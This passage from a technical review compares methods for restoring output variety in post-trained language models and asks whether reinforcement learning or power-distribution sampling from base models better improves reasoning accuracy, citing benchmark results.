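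Wang and colleagues compared the methods by the area under each method's quality-diversity curve, averaged over 22 pairs of measures and three datasets. BACo scored 0.403, the best earlier method 0.261, and the post-trained model alone, at a range of temperatures, 0.186. But the post-trained model supplied more of the overall frontier than BACo did, 39 percent compared with 33 percent. Its share came largely from measures of wording, which give high scores to the long, poor texts it writes at high temperatures. On measures of meaning, BACo supplied 41 percent and the post-trained model 29 percent.

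Four expert annotators compared BACo with the post-trained model at settings where a reward model gave the two almost equal quality scores. They judged BACo's answers more varied in 79 percent of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64 percent on prompts from real conversations. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench, so the reward model's scores did not reflect something that mattered to the annotators.

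The gain depends on having a base model. When Wang and colleagues paired two post-trained models under the same rule, the area on NoveltyBench was 0.014, compared with 0.474 when they paired a base model with a post-trained one. Requiring a base model limits who can use BACo, because companies that sell access to closed models rarely offer the base versions. BACo also has to keep both models in memory and run both on the text. The base model has no safety training, and Wang and colleagues recommend using BACo with a content filter.

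### Do these methods refute the claim?

BACo restores variety without changing any weights, which contradicts the claim of Karouzos and colleagues as worded. But the variety comes from a distribution that never collapsed, so BACo doesn't show that the post-trained model still contains the missing variety.

Verbalized sampling is stronger evidence against the claim, because it uses only the post-trained weights and changes the prompt to sample from a different conditional distribution of the same model. Two papers suggest why this can work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the finding in its title, and includes a prompt in which a model is told that it had answered 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 requests for a digit. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that such failures grow with every stage of post-training, although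 the same models can describe the correct distribution in a single answer. At least some of the lost variety is therefore still in the weights, but a request for one answer doesn't bring it out.

The claim holds up better if it is limited to programs that keep the same model and prompt. In that case, an output filter leaves the odds among good answers as skewed as before, a cutoff loses valid answers, and a higher temperature adds invalid ones. Rejection sampling towards an even spread could still work, but it becomes very slow once one answer is thousands of times as likely as the others. Verbalized sampling avoids these problems by changing the prompt, but about a third of the variety in Tulu's poems was still missing.

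Most direct comparisons between training and post-hoc control use temperature as the control. Li and colleagues sampled from the original, GRPO and DARLING models at several temperatures. DARLING had the best curve of quality against diversity at both model sizes, and no temperature setting of the other two models matched it. The results for DivPO and the tags also suggest that training works better than adjusting temperature.

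*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares the two groups more fully, testing three training methods (its own, DivPO and DARLING) against repeated sampling and a prompt that has the model write a random string before it answers. It treats the groups as complementary, since a user can prompt a retrained model in the same way. It doesn't test verbalized sampling or BACo, so it doesn't show whether the strongest methods that need no training can match DARLING on the same model.

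Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with training in one test, where models played people being asked to donate to charity. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling matched the human distribution of donations about as well as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on real conversations. The Llama model was probably much smaller than GPT-4.1, so the result is more useful for choosing between these two systems than for comparing the two methods.

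Whether training or verbalized sampling takes less computation depends on how many answers the user needs. Verbalized sampling writes five answers at a time, which adds little computation if the user wants all five. If the user wants only one, the program discards four. Training that restores the same variety would save those four answers per request, so if it took as much computation as writing three million answers, it would make up for that after 750,000 requests.

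## Reasoning accuracy from a base model: more sampling or reinforcement learning

Variety also matters when a problem has a single right answer, because a model that makes varied attempts is more likely to find it. To improve reasoning, developers commonly use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual algorithm is GRPO, the baseline in the DARLING experiments.

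In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give answers the base model could already give. If it only makes those answers more likely, drawing more samples from the base model might achieve the same result without training.

### One draw against many

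Pass@1 is a model's average accuracy with one draw per problem, and pass@k is its chance of getting at least one correct answer in k draws. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each draw, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each of them on 2 percent of draws. After training, the model solves the first on 90 percent of draws and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 percent, but pass@k cannot exceed 50 percent. The base model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at 35 draws and reaches 99 percent at 256.

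Yue and colleagues found that, among models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, those trained with reinforcement learning had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 draws. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

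The base model solved nearly all of the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems.

By contrast, a model distilled on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. Training can therefore extend what a model can solve, at least when the training text comes from a stronger model.

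### Is a rare answer an ability?

A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and 256 samples give it many chances to do so. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

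A harder objection is that the line between a new ability and a rare one depends on k, the number of draws per problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 draws, a test with 256 draws will nearly always count it as unsolved. Training that raised the success rate to one in two would then seem to have added an ability, although the base model could already produce the answer. Whether or not the ability counts as new, a user would need two draws on average instead of 10,000.

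Other researchers dispute the result itself. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study in which models trained with prolonged reinforcement learning outperformed base models even on broad pass@k tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees in its title. The decline Yue and colleagues measured may therefore depend on how and for how long developers train their models.

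Simple adjustments didn't prevent this in the experiments. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

Which model is more useful depends on whether the user has a reliable way to check answers. A program with such a checker can sample answers from the base model until one passes. Without a checker, the user needs a high pass@1, where reinforcement learning has the advantage.

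### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to raise the base model's pass@1 without training or a checker. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on answers that are already likely, sampling could do the same directly. Their target is the *power distribution*,

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where p(y) is the base model's probability for a complete answer y and the sum runs over all complete answers y′. At α = 1 this is the base model. Higher values favour the most probable answers.

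The power distribution applies the whole-text temperature used in selective sampling, with T = 1/α, so it differs from ordinary temperature, which is applied to each token. Suppose an answer can open with A or B. A leads to one answer with probability 0.4, and B leads to six answers with probability 0.1 each.

With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so sampling from it gives A 73 percent of the time. Token-level sharpening gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so sampling gives A only 31 percent of the time. Stronger sharpening widens the gap. At α = 4, sampling gives A 98 percent of the time with the power distribution and 16 percent with token-level sharpening.

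Sampling from the power distribution could help with reasoning because a correct solution may be more probable than any single mistake but less probable than all the mistakes together. This distribution favours openings that lead to a few probable answers over openings that lead to many improbable ones.

Sharpening helps only if probable answers tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato proved that the rate at which expected accuracy on a prompt changes with α equals the covariance between correctness and log p(y) under the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y)^α. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, a common misconception has 0.35, and 35 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Accuracy rises from 30 percent at α = 1 to 42 percent at α = 2, because sharpening makes the rare mistakes much less likely. It then falls to 35 percent at α = 4 and approaches zero as α grows, because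 the misconception is more probable than the correct answer and sharpening widens that gap.

### Rewriting an answer until it is probable

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. They set α to 4, and the program works as follows:

1. The base model extends the answer by a block of 192 tokens at T = 0.25.
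2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α · q(old)/q(new)), where q is the probability of writing the replaced passage at the lower temperature. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the program moves on to the next block.

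If the rewrites came from the base model at T = 1, q would cancel one factor of p in the acceptance ratio, leaving [p(new)/p(old)]^(α−1). At α = 4, a new version half as probable as the old one would then have a one-in-eight chance of acceptance. With enough attempts, the accepted texts follow the power distribution, and ten attempts per block approximate it.

Karan and Du compared this sampler with models trained with GRPO on other problems from the collection MATH500 was drawn from. They also tested programming with HumanEval and science with GPQA, a set of 198 difficult questions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final answer per problem.

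| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | T = 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | T = 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
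| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | T = 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On the two Qwen models, GRPO scores three to four points higher than power sampling on MATH500, but power sampling scores higher on programming, which the GRPO training didn't cover. Its programming lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is six problems out of 164. The Phi results are weak evidence about GRPO in general, because training barely improved that model's mathematics and lowered its programming score below that of plain sampling.

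On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone gives 60 to 80 percent of power sampling's gain over plain sampling, depending on the model.

Power sampling has a clearer advantage when the user draws several answers. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than one. It also beat plain sampling at small k and matched it at large k, so it raised pass@1 without reducing coverage.

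The sampler needs much more computation than plain sampling. It generates about M · T/(4B) times as many tokens, where T is the length of the answer, B is the block length, and M is the number of attempts per block. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The multiple grows in proportion to the answer's length, so with the same settings, an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as plain sampling.

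### Faster samplers

The rewriting attempts are also slow because each must finish before the next begins. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoided them by correcting the token-level probabilities. They proved that the power distribution chooses the next token v with probability proportional to

p(v)^α · ζ(v),

where ζ(v) is the sum of p(continuation)^α over all the ways the answer could continue after v. In the example with α = 2, ζ is 1 after A and 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 after B. Multiplying the token-level weights of 0.16 and 0.36 by these factors gives 0.16 and 0.06, as before.

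The program estimates ζ by sampling eight short continuations for each of the eight most probable candidates. It works on blocks of tokens because estimating ζ at every token would take too long. A statistical correction reduces the bias from using so few continuations, and omitting it lowered scores by about 4 percent on average.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this reduced the time per problem from 2.5 to 0.22 minutes, and accuracy was 75.8 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for the original sampler. The smallest speed-up was for a DeepSeek model on GPQA, where the time fell from 0.63 to 0.25 minutes.

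Ji and colleagues also tested majority voting, which draws 16 ordinary answers and returns the most common final result. On the same model and benchmark, it scored 78.9 percent, higher than either power sampler and about the same as GRPO's 78.5. Voting is simpler, but it requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. On GPQA, it scored 38.4 percent, below the new sampler's 40.9.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) instead generates 64 drafts in parallel, sampling at temperature T = 1/α and giving each draft a weight. At every step, it multiplies each draft's weight by Σ p(v)^α, summed over all possible next tokens v. This factor is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and much smaller when the probability is spread over many tokens. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, the method discards low-weight drafts, copies high-weight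 ones and resets the weights. At the end, it picks one draft at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

In the example, token-level sampling starts 31 percent of drafts with A and 69 percent with B. The first factor is the same for every draft. The second is 1 for drafts that start with A and 1/6 for those that start with B, so the weighted shares are 73 percent for A and 27 percent for B, which match the power distribution.

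On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Power-SMC scored 76.1 percent and took 1.46 times as long as plain sampling, while the rewriting sampler took 18.2 times as long. Across all models and benchmarks, Power-SMC took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as plain sampling, and the rewriting sampler took 10 to 43 times as long. Although Power-SMC finishes sooner, it writes up to 64 drafts per answer, far more text than the rewriting sampler's ninefold increase. It is fast because a GPU serving one request has spare capacity to write drafts in parallel. A busy server already uses that capacity for other users' requests, so it would probably benefit much less.

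Power-SMC's lead over GRPO in programming also looks larger than it is. Azizi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scores 78.1 percent on HumanEval with Power-SMC and 56.1 percent with GRPO. But the base model scored 64.0 percent with plain sampling in their tests and 32.9 percent in Karan and Du's, while both papers give the same GRPO score, so the two methods were probably not tested under the same conditions.

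### The model's own probability as a reward

Tomihari and Sato showed in May 2026 that a form of reinforcement learning has the power distribution as its optimum. The reward is the base model's own log probability, r(y) = log p(y), and training includes the usual KL penalty with strength β. Like the raters' preference for typical text, this reward raises the base model's probabilities to a power. The exponent is α = 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. A developer can therefore reach the same distribution by sampling or by training.

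This result doesn't cover GRPO with checked answers, where the reward depends on correctness. With a weak KL penalty, the target of that training is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Methods with different targets can score about the same on a benchmark, so power sampling's success is only indirect evidence that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's distribution.

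Tomihari and Sato moved the sampling effort into training by running the rewriting sampler on 500 MATH problems and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its answers. The training used no reference answers. Fine-tuning raised the model's MATH500 score from 50.8 to 64.3 percent with plain sampling and from 68.3 to 72.2 percent at a temperature of 0.25. The original model scored 71.4 percent with power sampling. The fine-tuned model at low temperature matched that score with only one ordinary draw per answer.

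Training directly towards the power distribution can fail because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such training made answers shrink until they were very short. When they rewarded the average log probability per token instead, answers eventually became repetitive. To solve this, they learned a correction for length and divided the difference between the model's and the target's log probabilities by the number of tokens.

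Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.17 percent over six benchmarks with the corrected objective, compared with 42.38 with GRPO and 39.80 with power sampling. But Chen and colleagues also penalised answers that lacked the expected format. In a smaller model, training with this penalty alone raised the average from 20.87 to 29.92 percent, and adding sharpening raised it to 34.30. About two thirds of that model's improvement could therefore have come from formatting.

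The samplers' answers stayed at a normal length instead of collapsing. The samplers may work partly because they only approximate the power distribution and never reach the very short answers it favours.

### One answer in place of the search

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, trained a model on its own drafts. For each training question, the model generates 16 drafts in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. The program copies or discards drafts as Power-SMC does, then trains the model by maximum likelihood on the finished drafts, weighting each by its probability under the power distribution relative to how often the model generates it. An optional second term keeps the model's next-token probabilities near those of the frozen copy at T = 0.25.

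Like Tomihari and Sato's method, this needs no reference answers, but the model learns from drafts it writes as it trains instead of from a set written beforehand.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B at T = 0.25, the trained model scored 78.5 percent on MATH500 with a single answer, compared with the published 76.1 percent for Power-SMC with 64 drafts. On GSM8K, the trained model scored 91.1 percent and Power-SMC scored 87.6 percent. Two more training runs did slightly better on both benchmarks.

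However, the published scores come from a different test procedure. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested both methods on the same 250 problems, the original model scored 66.8 percent with one answer and 79.2 percent with a 16-draft sampler. The trained model scored 78.4 percent, two problems fewer than the original model with the sampler, and using the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points. This is good evidence that training can replace the sampler, but it only weakly supports the claim that training does better.

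Training generated 9,600 drafts in total, while sampling adds 15 extra drafts for every answer. The totals are equal after only 640 answers, and beyond that training requires fewer drafts, not counting the scoring and weight updates.

They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with this method and with GRPO, using 9,600 generated answers for each. The new method scored 3.75 points higher on MATH500, 4.0 on GSM8K and 5.4 on AIME, but each difference was less than two standard errors. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, which happened in 39 percent of its groups. This was too little training to tell which method is better at a normal scale. The new method also helped after GRPO, raising the MATH500 accuracy of a GRPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at T = 1 from 64.0 to 73.3 percent.

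### Removing wrong answers from the target

When a checker exists, it can be used to define the training target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts from the base model's distribution with all wrong answers removed, which is what an output filter with a perfect checker would produce. Rare correct solutions therefore remain available.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty has nearly the same target. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute its loss of variety to how training measures distance from that target. Reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence of the model from the target. Suppose a problem has two correct proofs, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that always writes the first proof has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, so losing the second proof barely matters. But the divergence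 is infinite if the model ever writes a wrong proof, because the target gives wrong proofs zero probability.

The reverse divergence, of the target from the model, instead penalises leaving out a correct proof more than giving wrong answers. It is infinite for the model that never writes the second proof. For a model that writes the two proofs with probabilities 0.45 and 0.05 and is wrong half the time, it is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the base model minimises this divergence.

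The choice between the two measures matters only because real training doesn't reach the exact target. If it could, either measure would lead there. The new method uses a family of divergences with a setting between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the measure that protects variety and 1 gives the one that reinforcement learning uses.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They measured precision by pass@1 and coverage by pass@256. Models trained with different settings lay along the frontier between the two. High settings gave the best precision, and low settings gave better coverage than any earlier method they tested.

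For theorem proving, coverage may matter more. The checker rejects every wrong proof, so a model with low precision just needs more samples. But if a model no longer generates the only workable approach to a theorem, more samples won't produce a proof.

### Larger models and longer answers

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. There is some evidence that power sampling works in larger ones. With Qwen2.5-32B, Ji and colleagues measured MATH500 accuracy of 57.7 percent with plain sampling, 68.2 percent at a low temperature and 74.8 percent with power sampling. But they didn't test a GRPO version, so the result doesn't show how sampling compares with reinforcement learning at that size. The largest model in the on-policy distillation study, with 14 billion parameters, reached 84.0 percent after training, only two points more than it scored before training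 at its better temperature.

Another limitation is that many of the comparisons rely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness, as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues acknowledge. Tomihari and Sato also couldn't fully rule out that the models had seen benchmark problems in pretraining.

Sampling seems to add less to models that have already had reinforcement learning. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, the faster sampler raised MATH500 accuracy only from 49.2 to 50.2 percent. Power-SMC raised it from 73.6 to 77.8 percent on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, but by more than 20 points on each of the two Qwen2.5 models. The strongest current models have had far more post-training than any of these, so sampling may also add little to them.

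Their answers are also much longer. Karan and Du limited answers to 3,072 tokens. With the same settings, their sampler would generate nearly 400 times as much text as plain sampling for a 30,000-token answer. The parallel samplers avoid that growth, but none of these studies tested them on chains of thought that long.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion is similarly limited because it concerns the training methods and open models of early 2025. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks in which a model interacts with an environment could produce abilities that the base model lacks, but their experiments don't test this.
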